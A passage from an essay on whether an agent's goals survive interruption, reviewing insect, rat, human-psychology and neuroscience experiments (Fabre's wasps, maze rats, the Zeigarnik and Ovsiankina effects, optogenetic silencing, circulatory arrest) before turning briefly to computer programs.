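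But a routine explains only one of Huber's results. A caterpillar running through a fixed sequence should go from the sixth stage to the seventh, whatever hammock it is in. The first caterpillar instead did the work that its new hammock lacked, as it would if its goal were a finished hammock. The second did work that its hammock didn't need, as it would if it were following a routine. Someone who saw only one transfer might therefore decide whether the caterpillar had a goal based on which one they saw. Both results would also occur if a caterpillar always continued from the hammock's stage or its own, whichever was earlier. Following that rule would usually produce a finished hammock, but it wouldn't require the caterpillar to have any idea of one.

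### The wasp and the cricket

Digger wasps have played a much larger part in the argument than caterpillars. A female of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it in the burrow as food for her young. She drags the cricket to the entrance, leaves it there while she goes inside for a moment, then comes out and pulls it in. In an experiment published in 1879, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre waited until the wasp was inside and then moved the cricket a few inches away. She came out, fetched it back to the entrance and went inside again without it. Fabre repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she was still doing the same thing when he stopped.

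Moving the cricket is technically a disturbance, because it doesn't change the wasp's own mechanism. But its effect is more like a reset, because the wasp goes back to an earlier step and behaves as if she had no record of having just visited the burrow.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) followed this experiment through a century of research and found that the results were mixed from the start. Every wasp that Fabre tested in the first colony kept repeating the visit. In another colony of the same species some distance away, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in by its antennae after two or three trials, and sooner or later her neighbours did too. The next day, in a third place, the wasps repeated the visit every time. Fabre decided that the wasps that kept repeating the visit were the normal ones, without explaining why. Keijzer points out that this suited Fabre's view that insects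 act from instinct and cannot reason.

The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on a related wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day the wasp repeated her visit four times, and the fifth time she dragged the grasshopper straight in. The next day she dragged it straight in after they had moved it four times, and on the last day after seven visits. She escaped the loop each time, but she was no quicker on the last day than on the first, so the counts give no evidence that she learned from escaping.

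Later researchers used better methods and other species. Around 1940, Gerard Baerends studied *Ammophila* wasps, which hunt caterpillars, and could make them repeat the visit up to twenty times before they stopped. Walter Teschner confirmed this in 1959, but wasps of another *Ammophila* species repeated the visit only three or four times. In 1979, Ribi and Ribi reported "several" repetitions in an Australian *Sphex*.

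The most systematic test was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen positions in random order, between 2 and 8 cm from the entrance, and finally put it back where the wasp had left it. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in from one of the new positions, five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen of the wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five pulled the prey in from a new position.

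The visit is also more useful than it seems. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they come out head first and can seize the prey. A wasp that does this couldn't skip the visit without learning to turn round at the entrance instead. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time was almost certainly adaptive, since prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. A pilot who restarts a checklist from the beginning after an interruption also repeats steps, and people don't take this as evidence that she doesn't care about flying safely.

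On sandy slopes, the caterpillar slides away without an experimenter moving it. Teschner watched one wasp, number 91, bring her caterpillar up a steep slope to the entrance six times and fail each time to grab it quickly enough after turning round. The seventh time, she held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it to a spot above the entrance, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in.

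Baerends also found that his wasps can resume work at the right point after much longer interruptions, though the same wasp may need twenty rounds to drop one step at the entrance. A female stocks several burrows over the same few days. She puts one caterpillar in a burrow, lays an egg, closes the entrance and goes off to work on another nest. Later she returns without prey, inspects the first burrow, and then brings it more caterpillars. Baerends changed the contents of artificial plaster nests and showed that what she finds on this inspection affects how much she brings for the rest of the day, and even on the next.

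### How the wasp became an automaton

Few of these results reached philosophers. In 1963 Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story in a popular book about the brain. His version includes the forty repetitions but mentions neither Fabre nor any wasp that stopped repeating. He compared the behaviour to subroutines in a computer's permanent memory, which run whenever the right input appears. Keijzer traces Wooldridge's version to *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book then describes the Peckhams' wasp, which Wooldridge left out.

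Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge's passage in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett had used the story since 1973, and in *Elbow Room* (1984) he used it to express a fear about free will, that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Others treated the story as established fact about insects. Kim Sterelny wrote that *Sphex* has one invariable pattern of behaviour, and Peter Carruthers wrote that the wasp seems to have no conception of the sequence's overall goal.

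One argument is that a digger wasp must be running a routine, with no goal of her own, because she starts over whenever somebody moves her cricket. This is close to the mechanism argument. Keijzer's main objection is that many wasps don't start over every time. He adds that there are practical reasons for repeating the visit to the burrow, and that the test concerns a tiny part of what digger wasps do. Even if some of them get stuck there, it doesn't follow that their behaviour is rigid in general, let alone that all insect behaviour is.

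Keijzer also suggests why people have kept telling the story. It is useful to dualists, who think that minds are separate from matter and can cite the wasp as a creature without a mind. It is equally useful to materialists, who can argue that if the wasp's apparent intelligence is only mechanism, so is ours. He also suggests that people stop seeing something as an agent once they can control it. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson, a display that usually looked alive no longer did when viewers could start it whenever they liked. Keijzer offers both ideas as hypotheses. If the second is right, people have reason to distrust their impressions of any agent they interrupt, because they are in control. Anyone with Maya's phone number can stop her making tea as often as they like, but they can't learn from this whether she wants any.

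Newen and Bartels (2007) defend the wasp story in a footnote, saying that the general idea is clear even if the example is unsuitable. That defense is enough for Dennett's worry about free will, which requires only that a sphexish creature could exist, but it doesn't support citing the wasp as evidence about real insects.

The flexible wasps in Keijzer's history don't change the fact that Brockmann's twelve wasps repeated the visit fifteen times. But it is hard to see why this repetition should show that they had no goal. Each time, the wasp brought her prey back to the entrance, and when Brockmann finally left it there, the wasp always pulled it in. If persistence were enough to show a goal, Fabre's wasp showed plenty of it. But we can accurately describe her forty trips either as a routine starting over forty times or as forty corrections on the way to a stocked burrow.

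### Rats that moved differently

Fabre and Brockmann changed the wasp's surroundings. Experimenters working with rats also changed the movements an animal could use to do its task, so they could test more directly what the animal had stored.

An early theory was that a rat runs a familiar maze as a chain of movements, and Carr and Watson (1908) proposed that the feel of each movement sets off the next. They built a maze with long alleys that they could shorten without changing the order of the turns. When they did, rats that had learned the long version ran too far and hit the end walls, as Curtis (1936) recounts in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*. The rats had evidently learned something about how far to run and were not just looking for the next opening. According to Lashley and Ball (1929), Carr and Watson also found that a distracted rat could get its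 bearings again by running some segment of the maze, much like Darwin's singer going back a line.

If the theory is right, the rat's only record of its place in the sequence is the feel of what it has just done. Walter Hunter's 1920 experiments show how limiting that would be. He had rats pass the same junction repeatedly and rewarded them for turning in a fixed order. They easily learned to alternate left and right, but they never learned left, left, right, right. In a pure chain, a left turn would have to trigger another left turn the first time and a right turn the second time, although it feels the same both times. A robot that keeps a count of its steps can tell the two left turns apart. After an interruption, the robot should be able to continue from where it stopped if its count survives, whereas a rat that has lost the feel of its last turn should have to run part of the maze again.

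Lashley and McCarthy (1926), in *The Survival of the Maze Habit After Cerebellar Injuries*, tested the chain theory by damaging the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. They trained seven rats in a maze with eight dead ends until each had made ten error-free runs in a row. They then destroyed part of each rat's cerebellum, waited at least ten days and put the rats back in the maze.

Rat 4 had lost most of hers. A month after the operation, she walked with her legs stretched out in front of her, dragging herself along in lunges as if pulling a heavy weight. She ran the maze ten times without a wrong turn, but took 801 seconds in all, compared with 229 seconds for twelve runs before the operation. Two rats that were also blind made no errors either, and three others made between 9 and 15 errors before they met the standard again.

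Rat 5 lost her whole cerebellum and showed no sign of remembering the maze. She needed 78 runs to meet the standard again, compared with 48 when she first learned it. Lashley and McCarthy did not attribute this to the missing cerebellum, because she had also had an infection, and they had seen equally bad losses in rats whose infection was confined to the scalp. But her relearning shows that a rat can master the maze without a cerebellum.

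Lashley and Ball went on to cut tracts in the spinal cord, which carries signals from the muscles and joints to the brain. Most of the rats moved with obvious difficulty but still more or less knew the maze, even in the dark. Curtis lists four explanations that Lashley considered:

- The rats had switched to other senses, though Lashley thought that his controls for sight and smell made this unlikely.
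- Signals from the neck were still reaching the brain, because they enter the spinal cord above the cuts.
- Signals from the rest of the body travel by so many paths that no single cut stopped them all.
- The brain holds a central record of the general direction and order of the turns, and the rat can follow it without feeling its own movements.

Lashley preferred the last explanation, though he admitted it was vague. That explanation replaces the chain of movements with a list of turns, which is still a routine. A rat could follow "left, right, right, left" whether it was running normally or lunging, without representing the food at all. So the rats' knowledge of the route survived the operations that disabled their usual way of moving, but it is unclear whether that knowledge included the goal.

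D. A. Macfarlane obtained a similar result in 1930 without surgery. He trained rats to swim through a flooded maze and then put in a floor so that they could go through it on foot. They still took the right route, using quite different movements. This counts against the idea that they had learned a chain of particular movements, but once again they could have found their way by learning a list of turns.

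Blocking the usual route would be a better test, because the usual list of turns would no longer lead to the food. If an experimenter closed off an alley and most of the rats then reached the food on the first attempt by a path they had never taken, they would have to know something about the maze besides the order of the turns.

Watson picked up rats and put them down elsewhere in the maze, roughly as Huber had done with the caterpillar. About 60% of the rats headed straight for the food, most of the others had to turn a corner first, and a few went back to the beginning. Later experiments at the University of Michigan showed that the result depends heavily on the floor. The Michigan maze was a row of identical sections. A left turn led from each section to the next, but in the last section the rat had to turn right to reach the food.

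John Shepard's rats ran a maze with a linoleum floor. Wherever he put them down, they turned right at the correct junction. He ruled out sight, smell and irregularities in the walls as cues. Then he swapped a piece of floor from the last section with one from the section before it, and many of the rats turned right one section too early. Shepard concluded that they were probably listening to the sound of the floor under their feet.

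Curtis laid the maze on sand, covered with oilcloth, to deaden the sound. After he had trained rats to turn left once and then right, they did this wherever he put them down, even when it no longer led to the food. The rats seemed to know where they were on linoleum, but on sand they ran through a routine. In 1936, Curtis made the routine useless by starting each rat equally often from three different points. The rats now did better than chance on every floor he tried, including deep sand, although they did best on smooth concrete. So they had been able to find local cues on sand, but had relied on a routine while it worked.

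Shepard's rats still don't clearly show a goal, because a rat could follow the rule "turn right where the floor sounds like this" without any thought of food. Packard and McGaugh tested something closer to a goal in 1996, as Whyte describes in a thesis on place learning. They trained rats to reach food in a T-shaped maze by turning, say, left, and then started each rat from the opposite side. A rat that turned left again had learned a response, and one that turned right, towards where the food had been, had learned a place. *Rats and Mazes*, a guide on a website about rat behaviour, says that rats rely on places when they have had only a few runs and can see plenty of landmarks. The outcome therefore depends on how long the rat has trained, as well as on what a rat can do.

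### Unfinished tasks

In the 1920s, Bluma Zeigarnik and Maria Ovsiankina, two psychologists in Kurt Lewin's circle, began interrupting people in the middle of tasks. Lewin held that forming an intention creates an inner tension that lasts until the person carries the intention out. If so, people should remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones, and they should tend to return to the unfinished ones. Zeigarnik tested the first prediction and Ovsiankina the second. The two effects named after them are easy to confuse because both concern unfinished tasks.

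Zeigarnik (1927) gave each person about twenty small tasks, interrupted half of them, and then asked which tasks they remembered. In her first experiment, 32 people recalled, on average, 1.9 times as many interrupted tasks as completed ones. Ovsiankina (1928) wanted to know whether people would return to an interrupted task without being told to, as Simply Psychology explains. In her first experiment, 28 people resumed the task or showed a tendency to resume it 91% of the time.

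Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined the results of 59 publications on these effects. Of these, 38 concerned recall, 20 resumption, and one both.

They found that Zeigarnik's method of calculation had inflated her figure. Suppose that one person recalls 8 interrupted tasks and 4 completed ones, and another recalls 4 interrupted and 8 completed. Their ratios of interrupted to completed tasks are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 and suggest that interruption helps memory. But together they recalled 12 tasks of each kind, so the ratio of the totals is 1 and there is no advantage. Zeigarnik's result falls to 1.61 when it is calculated from the totals.

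The second calculation gives an average of 0.99 across 38 publications, so people recalled interrupted and completed tasks about equally well. Ghibellini and Meier could also calculate an effect size for eight publications, including Zeigarnik's. This is the average difference in recall divided by how much that difference varies from person to person, and it was 0.15, a small advantage for interrupted tasks. Ghibellini and Meier suspect that awe of professors made Zeigarnik's volunteers in the 1920s unusually involved in the tasks, but the studies they reviewed can't test this.

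Resumption has held up much better. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks 67% of the time, with rates ranging from 36% to 100%. Ghibellini and Meier say this figure is only indicative because the methods varied so much. Some experimenters left people alone with the unfinished task, while others gave them something new to do and observed whether they resisted. More than a quarter of participants came from one online study, in which players were interrupted during a game by a message about a fake network problem and asked to wait 60 seconds. About 74% dismissed the message and kept playing.

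Ghibellini and Meier also note that 67% is well above a chance rate of 50%, but it isn't clear why chance should be 50%. Someone left alone with only a half-finished jigsaw may well pick it up out of boredom. The right comparison is with how often people return to a task they have finished, and Reeve and colleagues found in 1986 that people sometimes carry on with puzzles after solving them. Some people may therefore resume a task because they enjoy it, rather than to reach an unfinished goal.

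Other results are harder to explain that way. People went back to the old task even when they had an interesting alternative. They were less likely to go back the more the alternative resembled the old task, which makes sense if the alternative partly satisfied the same goal. If they had only been continuing a stored sequence of actions, doing a different sequence should not have made them less likely to return. In a study by McGraw and Fiala, students who knew beforehand that they would be paid for taking part were less likely to return to a jigsaw, although payment would not have made them forget how to do it. McGraw and Fiala concluded that taking part had replaced finishing the puzzle as the students' goal.

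Resuming a task and remembering it can also each occur without the other. Alan Baddeley (1963) gave people a minute to solve each of twelve anagrams and showed them the answer if they failed. They later recalled the answers to nearly twice as many unsolved anagrams as solved ones, although seeing the answers had left them nothing to resume. Malerstein (1969) interrupted patients with severe amnesia in the middle of a puzzle, and some of them resumed it without recalling it. They may only have been filling a twenty-minute wait, and Malerstein admitted that his manner or remarks might have influenced them. *Unfinished work tasks and work-related thoughts during off-job time* (Wendsche, Weigelt and Syrek, 2026) applies Zeigarnik's name to a third measure, thinking about unfinished work after hours, which people can do without resuming the work.

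This separation is a problem for the resumption argument, which depends on the premise that a person could take up a goal again only if something in her had kept it. The puzzle was in the room with Malerstein's patients and may have prompted them to start solving it again, as the kettle might prompt Maya to want tea. Good recall, as with Baddeley's anagrams, doesn't show that someone still has the goal either.

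### Why one interruption is rarely enough

Suppose Maya's flatmate pours the water for her while she is on the phone. If Maya comes back and pours more into the full cup, she seems to be following a routine, but if she takes the teabag out instead, she seems to have a goal. When nobody touches the cup, coming back to pour fits both explanations, because pouring is the next step both in her routine and towards a cup of tea. For the same reason, an experiment that leaves the unfinished task unchanged can't distinguish a routine from a goal, however many people resume the task.

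Changing the task during the interruption can separate the two, but a single change may mislead, as Huber's caterpillars show. The experimenter should make at least one change that leaves more to do and one that leaves less. She should also run more than a few trials, because the Peckhams' wasp looked like an automaton through the first three.

By this standard, the clearest evidence of a stored routine comes from the rats that ran into the walls of the shortened alleys and the rats on sand that turned left and then right from every starting point. Both groups kept following a routine that no longer led to the food. Better evidence of a goal comes from wasp 91, which changed her method when the usual one kept failing, and from people who lost interest in a task after doing a similar one. Lashley and McCarthy's lunging rat is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems, because she could have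 done just as well by following a list of turns.

Even a clear result shows only what was controlling the behaviour at that moment, and an agent can use a routine to pursue a goal. The rats that hit the walls were presumably still after the food. If Maya pours water into a full cup out of habit, she will probably tip some out and drink the rest. An observer who saw only the pouring might think she was just following a routine, and would have to keep watching to find out that she wanted tea.

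## Can a goal be paused or erased by acting on the brain?

Lashley and McCarthy permanently destroyed parts of their rats' brains and waited at least ten days before testing the animals. To find out what happens to a goal during an interruption, an experimenter has to stop part of the brain while the animal is in the middle of a task and let it start again a moment later. Optogenetics makes this possible in mice. Researchers alter the animals' genes so that certain neurons respond to light, then switch those neurons on or off with a laser. They usually silence a patch of cortex by shining the laser on neurons that inhibit their neighbours. Electrodes record brain activity before, during and after the silencing, so the researchers can look for signs of a plan while the animal is still waiting to act.

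### A plan with a backup

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to remember for about a second which way to lick. A mouse felt a pole with its whiskers, and the pole's position indicated whether to lick left or right for water. The mouse then had to wait for a signal before licking. During the wait, neurons in its premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements, fired differently depending on which way it was about to lick. Recording this preparatory activity is about the closest anyone can get to measuring a mouse's intention before it acts.

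Li and colleagues found that silencing the premotor cortex on one side of the brain for half a second during the wait had little effect on the mouse's choice, as long as the silencing ended at least 0.3 seconds before the signal. The activity then jumped to the level it would have reached without the interruption. "Somehow the activity catches up to where it needs to be," said Shaul Druckmann, one of the researchers, in Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016). Existing models had predicted that the activity would pick up where it had left off and then run late, as Maya does when she comes back from the phone.

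A single neuron can stay active on its own for only about ten milliseconds. A plan that lasts a second therefore depends on many neurons continually exciting one another, and once they all go quiet, they can't restore the plan themselves. The missing information had to come from elsewhere, and the obvious possible source was the premotor cortex on the other side, which was preparing the same lick.

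Two further experiments supported this. After the researchers silenced both sides at once, the preparatory activity no longer distinguished left from right, and the mice did badly. When they cut the connection between the hemispheres, each side could still maintain a plan, but a side that they had silenced did not recover, even though the other was undisturbed. So the plan survived one-sided silencing because the other side held a second copy that could correct the first. Druckmann compared the two sides to roller coasters running in parallel with a big rubber band between them. If one comes off its track, the band pulls it back to where the other is.

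Guo, Inagaki and colleagues (2017) point out in *Maintenance of persistent activity in a frontal thalamocortical loop* that after both sides were silenced, the mouse's premotor activity still predicted which way it would lick on each trial. The direction had become random, so the original plan had been erased and the activity had settled into one plan or the other without using what the whiskers had felt. If both directions were equally likely, about half of the new plans would have matched the old ones. On those trials the mouse licked the correct way even though it had lost its original plan. This is a laboratory version of the worry about premise 2 of the resumption argument, that an agent can take up the same goal again without having kept it.

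The mouse licked because it was thirsty, and licking left was only a means of getting water. The laser removed the decision to lick left, which the mouse had made less than two seconds earlier, but not its wish for water.

The backup works better in some mice than in others. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres at once while silencing one. Across 27 mice, correct choices fell only from 83.9% to 77.3%. But in some mice, silencing the left side also wiped out the signal on the right, and then neither side recovered well. The two sides had been signalling the same choice, but the right had depended on the left for it and so was a poor backup.

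Chen and colleagues traced this imbalance partly to training. The mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere drove the left instead. So whether a mouse's plan survives an interruption depends partly on how the mouse learned the task. Two mice that perform equally well may differ in this, and the difference may go unnoticed until the laser is turned on.

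Some evidence suggests that primates have similar backups. *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands* (Tschiersch, Umakantha and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from three macaques that had to remember for up to three seconds where a spot had appeared, then look there. The researchers could read the location from either hemisphere, and errors in the two readings predicted the monkey's own errors equally well. They compare this to keeping the same files on two hard drives, which is safer but leaves less room. They didn't silence any brain activity, so the study shows that there were two copies but not that one could have restored the other.

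The premotor cortex also cannot hold a plan on its own. Guo and colleagues silenced the parts of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, that exchange signals with it. Premotor activity fell to 6% of its normal level within about a tenth of a second. Silencing the premotor cortex cut activity in the connected thalamus to 25%. Silencing 55 other places across the surface of the cortex during the wait had no effect on the mice's choices. Chabrol, Blot and Mrsic-Flogel (2019), in *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, suppressed premotor preparation by silencing one of the cerebellum's output regions. In *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning*, briefly disturbing another part of the cerebellum early in the wait abolished the premotor signal for the rest of the wait. The plan seems to be a pattern of activity that several regions maintain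 together, and briefly disrupting some of these regions can end it.

### Pausing and rewinding a timer

In these experiments a signal told the mouse when to act, but in *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (Yang, Inagaki and colleagues, 2025), the mouse had to time its own action. A tone started each trial, and the first lick after a hidden delay of one to three seconds earned water. An earlier lick ended the trial without a reward. The delay changed without warning every 30 to 70 trials, and the mice adjusted within about ten trials.

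Many neurons in the premotor cortex, and in a deeper structure called the striatum, steadily increased or decreased their activity between the tone and the lick. Their activity changed quickly when the mouse was going to lick early and slowly when it was going to lick late. Yang and colleagues treat this as a timer that sets off the lick when it reaches a threshold. They then interfered with the timer in two places, for 0.6 seconds starting 0.6 seconds after the tone.

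| Area inhibited | Mice | Average delay to the lick | What the timer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex, both sides | 14 | 0.47 seconds | Paused |
| One type of neuron in the striatum, both sides | 6 | 1.0 seconds | Rewound |

The mice in the second group were also more likely not to lick at all. Inhibiting either area just before the tone did not change when they licked, so the laser did not simply leave them slow or confused.

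If the lick is delayed by more than the length of the interruption, that suggests the mouse lost some of the time it had already counted. But the delay alone can't prove this, because the striatum might just have taken longer to recover from the inhibition. The recordings are better evidence. While the premotor cortex was silent, activity in the striatum fell but did not disappear, and what remained still predicted when the mouse would lick. As soon as the laser switched off, activity in both areas returned to roughly its level before the interruption and began to climb again. When the researchers inhibited the striatum instead, activity in both areas gradually fell back through the states it had passed through on the way up, then resumed from the lower level.

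Yang and colleagues also compared the timer to an hourglass. Pausing it is like blocking the neck, and rewinding it is like turning it upside down for a moment. Suppose that a mouse licks when 90 grains have fallen and that 60 fall each second, so that it would normally lick after 1.5 seconds. If someone blocks the neck for 0.6 seconds, the lick comes 0.6 seconds late, whenever the block begins. Now suppose that someone turns the hourglass over for 0.6 seconds, which is long enough for 45 grains to run back:

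- **At 0.6 seconds**, only 36 grains have fallen, so all 36 run back and the glass is empty. Replacing them takes another 0.6 seconds, and the lick comes 1.2 seconds late.
- **At 0.9 seconds**, 54 grains have fallen and 45 run back. Replacing them takes 0.75 seconds, and the lick comes 1.35 seconds late.

A timer cannot go back past zero, so the effect of a rewind should depend on when it happens, while the effect of a pause should not. The researchers tried both starting times in the mice. The later interruption of the striatum changed the pattern of licks as expected in 6 of 7 sessions. The later interruption of the premotor cortex did so in only 3 of 15, and one session showed the opposite. Together with the recordings, these results make a good case that the two interruptions differed in kind and not just in strength.

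The timer's location is less clear. Most neurons in the striatum inhibit one another only sparsely, so the striatum probably can't keep count alone. Yang and colleagues think it may do so in a loop with the thalamus and other deep structures, while the premotor cortex supplies the input and follows the result. On this view, silencing the premotor cortex pauses the timer without erasing the time already counted.

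The effect of silencing the premotor cortex on a plan thus depended on the task. When a signal told the mouse when to lick, the activity caught up after an interruption, but when the mouse had to time the lick itself, the activity ran late. Catching up makes sense if the brain is preparing for an external event, since the signal comes on schedule despite the interruption. A timer with no other clock to correct it would have no way to make up the lost time.

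When researchers strongly silence the cortex and then release it, the neurons can fire in a burst that triggers a movement. A mouse may therefore lick just after the laser is turned off, and an experimenter could mistake this side effect of the method for the mouse resuming its task. Yang and colleagues kept the silencing short to reduce this rebound, and they analysed only each mouse's first day or two because the rebound grew over sessions.

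A timed lick is a very narrow goal. The laser paused or rewound only the timing of the lick, over a few seconds. The mouse wanted water before the tone and still wanted it afterwards. Making tea has several steps, each with its own purpose, and Maya could explain why she was doing them. Rewinding her to the moment before she put the teabag in would require changing what she remembers and what she believes about the cup, and nothing in the mouse experiments suggests that one switch in the brain does all of that.

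### Switching on an urge

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and stimulate the cortex with a weak current to find out which areas they must avoid damaging. The current interferes with the brain's normal activity, but it can add a desire instead of removing one. Unlike mice, these patients can describe the experience.

*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) describes electrical stimulation of seven such patients. According to The Psychologist, three received the current in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and four in the premotor cortex. Stimulating the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot, and stimulating the left gave them an intention to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although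 sensors on their muscles recorded nothing. Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, recounts that one man who had felt a desire to lick his lips then reported, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

Premotor stimulation had the reverse effect. The patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied it. One bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and turned his forearm, and when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no. On the standard theory, his movement was not an action, because no desire or intention of his caused it.

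The parietal patients are harder to classify. Without prompting, they described what they felt in words like "will" and "wanting to". Yong contrasts this with a 1991 experiment by Itzhak Fried, in which stimulating the supplementary motor area gave people an urge to move that seemed to go beyond their own will. The parietal urges felt like the patients' own, even though a surgeon had produced them. If that feeling were enough to make a goal one's own, these urges would qualify. But a desire to lick one's lips produced by stimulation is more like an itch than a decision, and is very different from an intention in Bratman's sense.

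In 2013 the neurologist Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported something closer to the stability that Bratman had in mind. They stimulated part of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, in two people with epilepsy who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. Both described a sense that some difficulty lay ahead, along with a determination to get through it. One compared it to driving towards a storm and having to get to the other side. When the researchers only pretended to switch on the current, neither patient felt this. Both were lying in a hospital bed, with nothing in particular to be determined about. This suggests that the drive to keep going is partly separate from any record of what one is trying to do. Someone could perhaps lose the drive but keep the record, so that she knew the tea was half made and didn't care.

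Electrical stimulation can also stop an action. In *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements after Stimulation of the Dorsoposterior Parietal Cortex in Humans* (2018), Desmurget, Richard and colleagues interrupted voluntary hand movements in 16 awake patients by stimulating a different part of the parietal cortex. This is the nearest human counterpart to silencing a mouse's premotor cortex mid-task, but we can't tell from the stopped hand whether the person still intends to move it.

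These experiments involved small groups of people with tumours or epilepsy, and two patients are too few to say how common Parvizi's result would be. The urge may also arise somewhere other than where the current enters, because neurons carry the current's effect to other regions. The experiments show that an outside event can produce a feeling of wanting to do something within seconds, without giving the person a reason to do it, but we can learn very little from them about goals that people keep for years.

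### Stopping the whole brain

For those, we need to look at much larger interruptions, the most familiar of which is general anaesthesia. A patient stops talking mid-sentence, lies still for three hours and wakes up still planning to repaint her kitchen. Patients are sometimes asked to count backwards as the drug takes effect, and they don't usually resume counting when they wake. That isn't good evidence that the drug erased a goal, though, because the counting had already served its purpose.

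Anaesthesia also doesn't show how the plan for the kitchen survived. Common anaesthetics such as propofol strengthen inhibition between neurons and push the cortex into slow, regular waves, but they don't normally silence it. Some pattern of activity might in principle have preserved the plan during the operation, as one hemisphere of a mouse's brain preserves a plan while the other is silent.

An operation called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest makes that much less likely. Surgeons use it for some repairs to the aorta near the heart, where they can't easily keep blood flowing to the brain while they work. They cool the patient, often to around 18 to 20°C, and stop the circulation, typically for up to about half an hour. The cold slows the brain's chemistry enough for its cells to survive for a time without oxygen. As the temperature drops, the electrical activity measured at the scalp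 slows, breaks into isolated bursts and finally goes flat. The surgeons then restore the circulation and warm the patient.

Most patients wake up recognisably the same people. They know their families and remember their lives. Some have strokes or lasting trouble with memory and attention, and the risk grows with the length of the arrest. The usual explanation for these problems is that cells died or were damaged, not that the arrest itself erased what the brain had stored.

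A person's memories and long-term aims can survive a halt in all measurable cortical activity. A flat recording doesn't prove that every neuron is silent, and a few deep in the brain may still fire occasionally. But a mouse lost its plan when its premotor cortex was silenced on both sides for half a second, because the plan depended on many neurons continuing to excite one another. Stray firing in a cold brain therefore seems unlikely to preserve a person's memories and long-term aims. A much better explanation is that the brain stores them in its physical structure, especially in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. That structure remains when activity stops, provided the cells survive, and it shapes the activity that follows.

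Ferrero points out that people remain agents while they are unconscious, and this case shows what their capacity to act can consist in. During the arrest, the patient's capacity consists in a structure that is completely inactive. If she still wants to repaint the kitchen during that half hour, she wants it in the way that a sleeping person knows French. Anyone who thinks a goal must be guiding something at every moment has to say that she has no goals until she warms up, and that she then has all the old ones again.

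### Asking the same question again

Transient global amnesia is almost the opposite case. The brain keeps running, and the person stays awake and talks normally, but for some hours she can't form lasting memories. It usually affects people in middle age or later, starts suddenly and ends within a day. The cause is uncertain, though brain scans often show tiny, temporary spots in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories.

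Patients typically ask what is going on, understand the answer and seem satisfied. A few minutes later they ask again, often in the same words and tone of voice, and they may do this dozens of times. They know who they are and recognise their families, and many can still carry out familiar skilled tasks. They also lose some memories from before the attack, sometimes going back months or longer. Most of these return, but they do not remember the hours of the attack itself.

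The patient keeps asking what is going on because she wants to know and has forgotten both the answer and the fact that she asked. A sensible agent with no record of its progress would also go back to the beginning. Anyone who knew only the sequence of questions might compare her to Fabre's wasp, which went back into its burrow forty times, but the repetition doesn't show that she lacks the desire to know.

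It is less obvious whether the patient has one goal all afternoon or a new one every few minutes. Each time, her puzzling situation prompts the question. Nothing connects the tenth question to the ninth except that situation and the sort of person she is, so a realist about intentions should probably say that she forms ten intentions with the same content. This repetition can happen by chance, as the randomised mice show, but here it happens because her situation and character stay the same.

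### Where the goal was

The mice and the patients suggest a rough division. An intention guiding current action, such as licking left or pouring the water, depends heavily on ongoing brain activity, and a short interruption in the right place can destroy it. An aim held for months depends on the brain's structure and can survive a complete stop in activity. Some process has to turn the first kind into the second. In transient global amnesia this process fails, so the patient can pursue an aim while she keeps it in mind but loses it when her attention moves on.

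The division between activity and structure isn't sharp. When the macaques studied by Tschiersch and colleagues began a new trial, traces of the previous location reappeared in both hemispheres, although the monkeys no longer needed it. One monkey also tended to look slightly towards the previous target. The researchers suggest that the earlier activity had briefly altered the connections between neurons, which then revived the old pattern. If so, even a memory that lasts a few seconds can slightly change these connections, and the brain may be able to restore some plans after a brief interruption in activity without a second copy running elsewhere. The mice's premotor plans evidently didn't change the connections enough for that.

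If Maya faints while reaching for the kettle to make tea, her brain briefly gets too little blood, and the activity guiding her hand is probably lost. But if the decision she made five minutes earlier to make tea has left a lasting trace, she may remember it when she comes round and finish the job. Otherwise, she will have to decide again.

One way to tell a remembered decision from a new one is to look at decisions that could easily have gone the other way. Suppose a patient who likes green and blue equally decides, before an operation with circulatory arrest, to paint her kitchen green. If patients like her had to work out afterwards what they wanted, about half would choose blue. If nearly all of them still want green when they wake, and nobody has reminded them, then their brains must have kept the decision itself, as well as the tastes that led to it, while cold and electrically silent.

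## What happens to a program's goal when the program is interrupted?

Engineers choose where a computer stores everything, and they can erase one part and leave the rest alone, so they can say exactly what an interruption removed. This is rarely possible with a brain, because researchers have to infer where it stores a plan by seeing which interruptions destroy the plan.

### Pausing, killing and restoring a process

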